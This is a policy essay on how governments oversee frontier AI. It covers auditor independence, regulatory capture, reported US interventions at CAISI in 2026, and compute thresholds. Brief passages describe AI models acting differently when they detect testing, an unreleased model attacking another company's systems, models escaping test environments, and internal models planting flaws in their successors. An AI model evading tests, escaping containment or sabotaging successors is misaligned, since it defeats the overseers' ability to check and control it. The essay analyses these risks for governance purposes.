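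Congress tightened the system in December 2020 but kept delegation. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it and review critical design features before it can delegate them. Manufacturers have to disclose more about systems like MCAS. The law also authorised money for more technical staff. These changes dealt mainly with design, but in January 2024 a manufacturing fault caused a panel to blow out of a MAX in flight. The FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, later admitted that the agency had been "too hands off", and the FAA put more inspectors in Boeing's factories.

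Boeing paid the people who checked the MAX for the FAA, so the closest equivalent in AI is a developer that evaluates its own model. Schwab and colleagues found that 90 of the 136 evaluation provisions allow or require self-assessment, while only 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Outside auditors would reduce the conflict of interest, but a regulator that saw only their conclusions might not notice when a later change to a model made those conclusions out of date, and developers change models far more often than Boeing changes aircraft. The FAA also had detailed standards and decades of experience, which a new AI regulator would lack.

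### Public capacity or private auditors

Some people respond to the shortage of experts by calling for governments to build their own capacity, because a state that cannot test a model has to rely on others' claims about what the model can do. Others, including Brundage and colleagues, would use private auditors instead.

AISI is good evidence that a public body can attract experts. It is weaker evidence that a regulator could do the same, because AISI doesn't have to defend its findings in court or inspect companies that resist. The AI Office may have to do both, and it has found recruitment harder. The 20 middle powers also couldn't all copy AISI at once, because they would be competing for the same engineers.

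Private auditors would also compete for these experts. An engineer who leaves AISI for an audit firm does not increase the number of experts. However, the firm could have that engineer work for several governments, and higher pay might eventually persuade more people to train. Private auditing also looks cheaper for routine work. On Brundage and colleagues' estimates, moderate audits of five developers would start at about $5 million in total, a fraction of AISI's budget. But that budget also pays for research, grants, and tests that draw on secret knowledge.

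The Boeing case is a reason to have a substantial public staff under either plan. A government that relies on auditors needs enough engineers to repeat some of the auditors' tests and to notice when a model has changed. It probably doesn't need enough engineers to examine every model from scratch, though nobody has established how many it does need.

Governments could settle this too by giving a public institute and several private auditors the same models with planted flaws, and the same access, time and money. They could also put errors into audit reports and see how many a small public team of, say, ten engineers caught. If the team caught nearly all of them, private auditing under light supervision would look much safer. If it missed many, the government would need a larger testing staff of its own.

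Agencies could also publish how long their technical posts take to fill and how long specialists stay. AISI's headcount of more than 100 would be less reassuring if its best engineers usually left after 18 months.

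## Whether a regulator can be independent of companies and of ministers

An agency that wants staff who can test frontier models will mostly have to hire them from AI companies, or hire people those companies would also like to hire. This creates a risk that the companies will influence the agency. Ministers can influence it too, because they usually control its budget and appointments. A measure that reduces one kind of influence can increase the other.

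### How companies come to steer a regulator

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator is steered towards the interests of those it regulates. It can happen without anyone breaking the law, and officials may believe all along that they are serving the public.

One way companies can influence a regulator is agenda-setting, or shaping which questions officials consider. If developers' safety documents focus on biological weapons, an agency may spend its first two years building tests for that risk and never ask how companies use unreleased models internally. The companies would then avoid scrutiny of internal use without having to argue against it.

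Companies can also influence an agency through the information they control. Without lying, a developer can answer questions faster when the facts help it, or offer a technical briefing in the week when officials are drafting a rule.

The revolving door is the movement of staff between an agency and the industry it oversees. Salary figures collected by Gardhouse and colleagues indicate that the best-paid specialists at the EU's AI Office could at least double their pay by taking a senior technical job at a leading AI company. An official who hopes to do so may avoid annoying a future employer. But companies also want people who understand difficult rules, which gives officials a reason to show their skill by enforcing them. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more American bank regulators left for the private sector in periods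 of intense enforcement, which is not what we would expect if officials simply traded leniency for jobs.

The last route to capture is a shared outlook. Officials who studied with a company's engineers and read the same papers may come to share their view of which risks are realistic. This is the hardest kind of capture to detect, because the officials would pass any check for conflicts of interest.

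Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture in American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 mentioned advocacy, 10 mentioned industry's influence on academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information. Seven mentioned deference to high-status companies, and seven mentioned influence over the media. The revolving door was not among these six most common answers. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily.

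This is an early finding from a small group. The counts measure how many experts mentioned each route, not how often companies succeed by using it. The interviews took place before any government had tried to enforce rules on frontier models.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studies twelve African evaluation projects and three joint testing exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. It distinguishes the authority to design a test from control of the computing power, data, funding and model access the test needs. In the African projects, evaluators who had only the authority to design tests never achieved more than partial independence. Kenya's institute, for example, built tasks on fraud and phishing for a joint exercise in 2025, but the published record doesn't show it running any models.

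The study has a small sample and relies on published documents, so it can't show how common these arrangements are. But it identifies a form of pressure that conflict-of-interest rules don't address, which METR faced when it relied on free access to OpenAI's models. Adan and colleagues treat an evaluator that relies on a provider's credits as having only partial control of its resources, and one with a grant that the funder can't withdraw at will as having full control for as long as the grant lasts.

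### Bank examiners and drug fees

Banking regulators placed staff inside the companies they supervised long before anyone proposed doing so in AI. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York based teams of examiners at several of the largest American banks. The examiners had continuing access and knew the banks well, but the New York Fed failed to act on much of the risk that was building up. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why.

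In a confidential report that later became public, Beim described excessive deference to the banks. He also described a culture in which staff feared contradicting their superiors and the search for consensus weakened their findings. One person he interviewed said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

An embedded evaluator at an AI company would face similar pressures, because they would depend on the company's engineers to explain its systems and so have a reason to stay on good terms with them. Moving evaluators between companies would help, but would also lose some of the knowledge that makes embedding useful. If it takes six months to learn a developer's systems and each posting lasts 18 months, evaluators spend a third of their time learning. A second team that never works at the company could instead review the evaluators' conclusions. Beim's findings suggest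 that the agency should also record disagreements, so that a junior examiner's warning reaches the people who decide.

The fees that drug companies pay the FDA illustrate a different risk. Congress introduced them in 1992, when the agency had too few reviewers and companies waited years for decisions. A company now pays more than $4 million to submit an application with clinical data, and gets no refund if the FDA rejects it. The money let the agency hire more reviewers, and reviews became much faster.

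In return for fees from drug companies, the FDA committed to deadlines. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry. Drug companies therefore help decide how their regulator will work. The FDA would also have to lay off many of its reviewers if the fees lapsed.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that medicines approved in the two months before a review deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA analysts disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, the deadlines may have done more damage than the fees. A government could avoid negotiated deadlines by setting a levy in law and giving companies no role in deciding what it pays for.

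Even a fixed levy would be awkward in an industry with so few companies. Suppose five developers each pay £20 million towards an agency that costs £100 million. The agency would lose a fifth of its income if one of them withdrew from the country, so it would have a financial interest in keeping every developer in the market. Legislators could remove that interest by guaranteeing the agency's budget for several years and covering any shortfall with public money.

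### The EU's tests for outside experts

The EU has written some of the most detailed independence rules for people who examine frontier models. They apply when the European Commission appoints outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Before appointing an expert, it must consider:

- whether the expert and a provider share ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources;
- whether the expert has previously carried out evaluations for the Commission;
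- whether the expert has had a contract with the provider under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

Each expert must also declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment. The Commission may end it if a change in the expert's circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence, or if a provider objects and proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria. That high standard of proof makes it harder for a company to delay an evaluation by challenging everyone who might carry it out.

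Including contracts with other providers is sensible, because an evaluator can favour a client by being hard on its competitors. If an evaluator finishes a project for Google in March and the Commission wants its help with a Meta model in November, the Commission has to take the Google contract into account.

The Commission can still appoint the evaluator, because it only has to weigh the factors on the list, and none of them disqualifies a candidate automatically. A stricter rule would exclude many of the most experienced testers, who gained their experience by working with developers. But this leaves the Commission a good deal of discretion, and outsiders can judge how it is used only if the Commission publishes its reasons for appointing people with recent ties to the industry.

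The rules contain much less about what experts do afterwards. If a provider's outside lawyers or technical advisers see the Commission's full file and then take a job with the provider within three years of the investigation, they and the provider must tell the Commission. The article on independent experts contains no similar duty. An expert could join a company a month after evaluating it, subject to continuing duties of confidentiality. A waiting period would close this gap, though the Commission might have to pay experts more to accept one.

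### Washington's interventions in 2026

None of these tests protects an evaluator from its own government. The American institute's experience in 2026 shows how much that can matter.

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025, FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that its main work would stay roughly the same. But under its new mandate, it also became the industry's main contact in government and had to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, as Oduro (2025) notes in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*. An institute that defends companies abroad has a reason to be lenient with them at home. Congress abolished the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

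In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new leader, Collin Burns, four days after he started. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, he was removed partly because of the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where he had worked as a researcher. In February the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology.

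The week after President Trump's order of 2 June, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the order. The report relied on unnamed sources, who said that CAISI was still testing models internally (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, republished in Hindustan Times). On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI resume publishing so that America would keep its competitive edge (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

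On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but that it understood officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

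The method came from a report by Amazon researchers, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen found only minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. It also said the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

On 25 June Axios reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. One of Axios's sources said Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

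The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

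In July, CNBC reported a requirement for government approval of partner lists, citing two unnamed people. A new White House clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, Gold Eagle, would handle the approvals, according to The Next Web's summary of the report. Quartz (2026) described the plan more cautiously, as a move towards controlling these decisions.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the unpublished framework that officials finished in August would have several parts of the administration review each model, with no single agency in charge. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) pointed out that developers the White House had not invited to discuss the framework did not even know the thresholds for inclusion. Such secrecy can favour the largest companies, because they can plan around rules that smaller rivals have never seen.

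CAISI lost another director when Chris Fall resigned after three months. The Commerce Department gave no public reason, according to Morris in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. The institute has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October a White House official told The Information that three of the institute's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, said that by 8 November CAISSI still had no permanent director and was not publishing its research.

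### The administration's account and its critics

The administration presents these steps as a response to more dangerous models. A source told Axios that officials had intervened over GPT-5.6 because its abilities were similar to Mythos's, and that they would treat other models of that calibre the same way. A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with Fable 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The White House says its reviews are voluntary for companies and that it doesn't approve releases.

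The last claim is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement, when he lifted the controls, that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Officials might answer that export controls and the voluntary reviews are legally separate, but the controls put pressure on developers to accept the reviews.

The legal basis for the June order is uncertain, because the government has not published it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. This law lets the Commerce Department send a company a private letter requiring a licence for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about semiconductor sales to China, but according to Just Security it had never used this authority so broadly.

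Critics disagree about what went wrong. David Sacks repeated his warning about the AI race, while investors quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* objected mainly to the lack of clear rules. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared "potential weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration". Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in a statute.

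Some evidence suggests that officials singled out Anthropic, but it is incomplete. The company was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, and it received an order while OpenAI received a request. But OpenAI faced restrictions within two weeks, which fits the administration's claim that it was responding to the models' abilities. Officials may also have treated OpenAI more gently because it had been working with them on GPT-5.6 before the order to Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the government's letter and test results.

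CAISI, the institute that could have supplied the facts, seems to have had little say in the decision. According to Transformer, it apparently tested the restricted model days before the model went offline, but the decision came from a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. If so, the problems of independence from companies and from ministers overlapped. Executives who can call the president don't need to capture a testing institute, because they can influence the people who overrule it. Some critics of CAISI's move towards the White House fear that officials could soften its findings to please the industry.

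There is a reasonable case for the move. The White House official quoted by The Information said coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions. Others told the Associated Press that a closer link could bring the institute more prominence and money. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its experience in June showed that an independent institute does little good if nobody listens to it.

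### Three ways to organise the body

Governments have put AI testers inside ministries, and the EU has put them inside the Commission. A legislature could instead create an agency and protect it from both companies and ministers. The table compares the first two arrangements with a strongly protected agency of this kind, which no government has yet set up for frontier AI.

| | Unit in a ministry (AISI, CAISSI) | Unit of the European Commission (AI Office) | Protected statutory agency |
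|---|---|---|---|
| Who can replace its head | Ministers or senior officials | The Commission | Nobody during a fixed term, except for misconduct or incapacity |
| Where its money comes from | The ministry's budget | The EU budget | A levy or multi-year grant set by the legislature |
| Who can stop it publishing | The ministry | The Commission | Nobody, apart from legal limits on revealing secrets |
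| How a company can challenge it | Usually by refusing to cooperate | Through the EU's courts | Through national courts |

A unit in a ministry is the quickest to set up and can be influential. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the British prime minister on AI, according to Transformer, so the institute's findings can reach the prime minister quickly. But a minister could change the unit's leader, budget or publication policy without asking Parliament.

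EU law forbids commissioners to take instructions from national governments, so the AI Office is better protected from them than from the Commission itself, which also promotes European industry and negotiates trade agreements. If the United States threatened tariffs over a fine on an American developer, the commissioners who would have to approve the fine would also be responsible for the trade dispute. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but they can't easily correct a decision not to act against a company.

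Statutory protections are stronger, but they still depend on a country's constitution and its politicians' restraint. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Seila Law* (2020) that Congress could not protect the single head of a powerful consumer finance agency from dismissal by the president. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although a statute limited the grounds for removing them. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, now helps lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders report to the president and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. An American AI agency would probably need to rely more on published reasons for its decisions and on the courts than on fixed terms of office.

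### When one protection weakens another

A fixed term stops a minister from dismissing a regulator who upsets a powerful company, but also from dismissing one who has grown too close to it. Similarly, an industry levy protects the agency from a finance minister who wants to cut its budget, but makes it depend on the companies it regulates. A yearly grant from taxes avoids this dependence but lets the minister cut the budget.

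A ban on recruiting from AI companies would reduce conflicts of interest, but it would leave a regulator with fewer people able to question what companies tell it. Ministers could also use the ban as a pretext for removing anyone who had worked for a company they disliked. A narrower rule would let a former Anthropic engineer join the regulator but keep them away from Anthropic's models for a year or two.

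Court review protects companies from arbitrary decisions, and it would have given Anthropic a clearer way to contest the June order. But companies are much more likely to sue over strict decisions than lenient ones, so an agency that wants to avoid lawsuits may become lenient. Legislators could balance this by letting others challenge a decision not to act. The EU has taken a small step in this direction. If a company that builds on another's model complains to the Commission, and the complaint leads to formal proceedings over a possible fine, the Commission must let the complainant comment before closing the case.

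A regulator independent of ministers is also less accountable to voters, who can remove a government that accepts too much risk but can't remove a regulator. The British committee's plan to let ministers decide which risks are acceptable therefore makes sense, as long as they can't also decide what the tests found. An agency could first publish its technical findings, with secrets removed, and ministers could then overrule its recommendation publicly and give their reasons. This would leave the decision with elected politicians while making it harder for them to act on a private call from a company executive.

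An agency could not safely publish every report in full, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks would help criminals. It could give the full version to a parliamentary committee with security clearance and, once the developer had fixed the problem, publish the parts that were not secret. Someone other than the minister would have to decide what counts as secret, because a minister could otherwise use the exception to withhold most reports.

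### Evidence of independence in practice

Laws and organisation charts show what protection a body has on paper. Adan and colleagues suggest checking whether, in practice, evaluators can choose what to test without a provider's approval, publish without restriction, keep testing from one release to the next, and try to break a model without risking their access.

On these tests, neither institute does very well. AISI publishes findings, but it depends on developers for access to unreleased models, and the interruption in September showed that another government can interfere with that access. CAISI has kept testing models but can't freely publish what it finds. Transformer points out that the companies' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. This might reflect differences in staff, in secrecy or in what companies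 chose to mention, so it doesn't measure independence directly.

How an agency treats similar models would be more revealing. It could publish a register of reviews, giving the dates, any changes it requested and the reasons for them. Researchers could then check whether companies on bad terms with ministers waited longer or faced stricter conditions than others with equally capable models. Because there are only a handful of developers, they would need several years of records, and a few unusual cases could distort the results. An outside panel could also reconsider old decisions with the companies' names removed, although experts would probably recognise some of the models.

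If an agency suddenly became lenient towards one company and strict towards another after an election brought in a new government, while the evidence about their models stayed the same, the likely cause would be influence from ministers. A sudden change after a senior official left to join a developer would suggest industry influence.

The strongest evidence of a regulator's independence would come from how it handled findings that somebody powerful wanted to suppress. If an agency published a damaging report about a company that ministers favoured, and kept its director and budget through the following year, that would be better evidence than its founding statute. Investigators could also look for reports that the agency finished but never released. Because this requires access to the agency's internal records, a legislature that wants to know whether its AI regulator is independent should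 give its own auditors the right to see them.

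## Which developers and models should face the most scrutiny

Anderljung and colleagues' principle that scrutiny should grow with risk is hard to write into law, because nobody knows how risky a model is before the testing that the law is meant to trigger. Legislators therefore use proxies they can observe early, such as the computing power used in training.

Any proxy for danger will sometimes select harmless models and miss dangerous ones. How much these errors matter depends on what the law requires once a model is selected. Suppose a first round of tests costs $500,000, and an untested dangerous model would cause $1 billion of damage. The tests are worth paying for if they have more than a 1-in-2,000 chance of preventing that damage. A government can therefore set a low threshold for a first test and accept many false alarms. An order that keeps a product off the market for months costs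 the developer far more, so officials should need better evidence than a proxy before issuing one.

### What each proxy gets wrong

The most common proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, so a law can apply before the model exists. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the Act's compute threshold or learning that it will.

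But compute doesn't measure how capable a model is. A developer that uses poor data can do a huge training run and still end up with a worse model than a competitor that used far fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years and about 6 × 10²⁴ in four.

Revenue and research spending show which companies can afford to comply, but they are poor measures of danger. A start-up with no revenue could train an extremely capable model with investors' money. The choice of threshold is also largely a matter of judgement. In 2025 Anthropic suggested exempting companies with revenue of up to $100 million, according to SD Times' *Anthropic proposes transparency framework for frontier AI development*, but Anthropic's 2026 framework uses $500 million.

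*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts money for security and evaluation as AI development spending. A company could therefore move closer to a spending threshold by spending more to make its models safer.

Some legislators would use the number of users to decide which developers to regulate. The law firm Alston & Bird describes a House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, that would cover a developer if its model had more than 10 million monthly users or downloads. Large training runs and significant risks to security, civil rights or public health would also bring a developer under the bill. Counting users makes sense for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice. It is less useful for catastrophes, because a single user might be enough to cause one, and a model kept inside the company has no customers to count.

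Measured capability is the trigger closest to what governments care about, but officials can't measure it until the model exists. A dangerous model can also look safe if the test is weak or if the model behaves differently when it detects that it's being tested. And the trigger covers only the abilities that somebody chose to test, such as the cyber abilities in President Trump's June order.

Using novelty to choose which models to scrutinize helps an agency avoid spending its time on minor updates. But it can also lead the agency to examine a weak new design and miss a routine update that enables a model to break into a network unaided for the first time.

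### How the main triggers differ

The table compares two sets of laws, a company's proposal and a bill.

| Rule | Compute | Other tests | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission can also designate a model below the line | In force |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force in California; others begin in 2027 |
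| Anthropic's framework | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Also AI revenue above $500 million, or more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research | Proposal |
| American AI Security Act | No published figure | Commerce Department would write rules for "covered foundation models" | Bill |

The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risks, but the provider can try to persuade the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also apply the strictest duties to a smaller model if the model's abilities or reach justify them.

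American thresholds are usually higher. CSIS traces them to President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, puts California's threshold at 10²⁶. Compute alone makes a company a "frontier developer" there, and revenue then decides whether it is a "large" one. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, would add a revenue test to the definition of a frontier developer. A company with a very large model but little revenue could then fall outside the definition altogether, instead of facing only the lighter duties.

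Anthropic's proposed framework would cover a company only if it also met a financial test, although the compute threshold is as low as the EU's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight* says the framework is likely to cover a handful of companies besides Anthropic, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Inspectors could then focus on the companies with the largest models, but a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model would be exempt.

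The American AI Security Act would let officials decide which developers and models face the most scrutiny. Officials could adjust the rules as models improve, but developers cannot yet tell whether the bill would cover them.

### Calculating a model's training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text in the training data. For each parameter, processing a token takes about two operations, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

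Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU would presume that this model poses systemic risks, while the state laws would not cover it. Its developer would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP with a model of the same size.

Training compute depends on a model's design as well as its size. Some models use only part of their network for each token, and for these the formula counts only the parameters in use. If the model above used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, training would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, putting the model below both thresholds.

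### Gaining ability below the line

Developers usually train a model further after its first long run, for example by rewarding it for solving programming problems. The EU and California count this later training towards the total, but a model can still receive a great deal of it before reaching their thresholds. The 400-billion-parameter model could receive another 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, almost twice its original training, before it reached the American threshold. A much smaller amount of training in hacking might make it far better at breaking into networks.

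Distillation trains a small model on a larger one's answers. Suppose the same 400-billion-parameter model generates 2 trillion tokens of training data for a 30-billion-parameter model. Generating the data takes about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, at two per parameter for each token, and training the small model takes 3.6 × 10²³. The total is about 2 × 10²⁴, a fifth of the EU's threshold. The small model will probably be weaker overall, but it might keep most of the larger model's skill in one dangerous field. Legislators could also count the operations used to train the larger model, but the threshold would then cover many harmless small models trained on its answers.

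A model can also do better with more computing power during use. The 400-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations to produce a token, so 10 million tokens of reasoning about one problem would take 8 × 10¹⁸. That is less than a millionth of what its training took, and the thresholds don't count it because it isn't training. A customer with enough money could run a thousand copies for a week and get results that the developer never saw in its tests. An agency that measures capability should therefore state how much computing power it allowed the model, and repeat the test if computing power becomes much cheaper.

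The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less training compute over time. The company proposes reviewing its criteria at least once a year and eventually replacing compute thresholds with capability thresholds.

### Models that stay inside the company

A threshold determines which models a law covers, but the law must also specify when its duties begin. Duties that begin at release would not have applied to the unreleased model behind most of OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face, however low the threshold.

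The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, an article on the German technology site Hardwareluxx, reports that experts therefore think the Act does not apply to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. It also cites a Euronews report in which a Commission official disagreed, saying the Act could apply if a model escaped its test environment and the escape affected the EU market.

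The official has a reasonable point, because an agent that breaks into another company's systems is no longer confined to a laboratory. But the Act describes real-world testing as a temporary trial to gather data, and an accident doesn't fit that description well. No court has settled the question. Even if the official is right, the Act would apply to such a model only after it had escaped, too late for an inspection to prevent the attack.

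The Commission has a stronger case when it asks about models already sold in Europe. Euronews reported that officials wanted information about security, outside evaluations and how the models' use is monitored. The answers could reveal weaknesses that also affect unreleased models, but the Commission would learn about them indirectly.

American campaigners want to close this gap. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked senators to require more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a more detailed proposal on 30 November. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he would require risk assessments for internal training and use, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company used a more capable model to improve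 its successors.

There are good reasons for oversight to cover models that developers use internally. An internal model may have fewer safeguards than the public version and more access to code and computers. If it helps to build its successor, it can introduce flaws that are hard to find later. But developers train and discard many experimental models, and officials could waste months reviewing ones that nobody would have used. Waiting for these reviews would also slow safety research, some of which relies on the newest models.

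A wait could substantially slow research at a company that develops models quickly. If a developer finished one model on 1 January 2027 and the next on 1 March, a 90-day wait would prevent it from using the first in this research until 1 April, a month after it finished the second. The 14-day wait that Anthropic plans to try would end on 15 January. That would delay research much less, but evaluators who need 20 working days could not finish before the developer started using the model.

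A narrower rule would exempt small experiments and require an assessment before a company gave a model internet access, control of important systems or a large part in the company's own research. The company would still have to report honestly when it gave a model any of these, and an embedded evaluator could check its reports.

Congress could also require scrutiny when a model escapes. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, notes that the bill's definition of a "critical safety incident" includes loss of control even if nobody is harmed. The commentary's author, who is not a lawyer, reads this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. Officials would learn of an escape sooner under this rule, but they would need a separate rule to inspect the model beforehand. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the bill to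 require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

### Models that anyone can download

In August 2026 the Trump administration decided to apply its voluntary reviews only to closed models, which developers keep on servers they control. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) suggests officials probably exempted open-weight models to help the United States compete with China, where DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of powerful models.

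Open weights also bring safety benefits. University researchers can examine a model's internal workings without asking its developer and keep testing it for as long as they like. A hospital can run the model on its own computers instead of sending patients' records to a company. Mandatory review could discourage small developers from publishing models that carry little risk.

But the case for testing before release is strongest for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall them or close the account of someone who is planning an attack. The exemption is even stranger because the American reviews are meant to give hospitals and water companies a head start on their defences, which they need most when the developer can't withdraw the model later.

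The exemption could also give developers a reason to publish weights, as a way to avoid a review, although companies that earn their money by selling access would have a strong commercial reason not to. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, complained that a voluntary framework that covers only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies. He wants a predictable process set out in statute.

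The EU exempts many open-source models from some paperwork, but not those that pose systemic risks. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would exempt fully open-source models altogether, so its count of downloads would matter mainly for models whose developers publish the weights but keep other parts secret.

A sensible test would compare a new open-weight model with those people can already download. Delaying the model would achieve little if it gave a criminal no more help than those do, but could matter a great deal if it were the first open-weight model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Officials can make this comparison only by testing the model before its release. They could not force a Chinese developer to wait, but they could test its model once it was released and warn the organisations most at risk.

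### Tiers, capability triggers and case-by-case review

Fixed tiers, such as those in the EU and California, let developers know in advance which duties apply. But they become outdated as training methods improve, so it matters who can change them. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new Act, whereas the 2025 Senate bill would require Congress to approve any change to its definition.

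Rules triggered by a model's capabilities follow the danger more closely. Under Congressman Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, the Commerce Department would designate models with abilities that could threaten national security or public safety. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* adds that developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days. But the department would need to know a good deal about a model before designating it, and until then the bill would not require the developer to report what the model could do.

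Some proposals combine the two approaches. The FRONTIER Act would base obligations on what a system can do (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). But a company's revenue and resources would affect its audits, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Case-by-case review lets officials respond to a danger that no threshold covers. The American restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June worked this way, and ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls them a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". But companies could not know beforehand what would trigger a restriction or what would end it.

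A government could use each method for a different decision. The 400-billion-parameter model could get a short test because its training compute exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. If the model could not do anything dangerous, its developer would face only light duties until the model changed substantially. If it could break into a simulated company network, evaluators would get deeper access, and officials would examine the safeguards before release. Officials would keep case-by-case powers for emergencies, but would have to give written reasons and set a time limit. This arrangement would still miss dangerous models below the compute threshold, so the agency would also have to test some models in that range.

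### Checking whether a threshold is well placed

An agency that tests only the models above its threshold can count how many of those turn out not to be dangerous, but not how many dangerous models fall below the threshold. AISI's results are not a reliable basis for estimating how many smaller models are dangerous, because the institute has concentrated on the most advanced ones.

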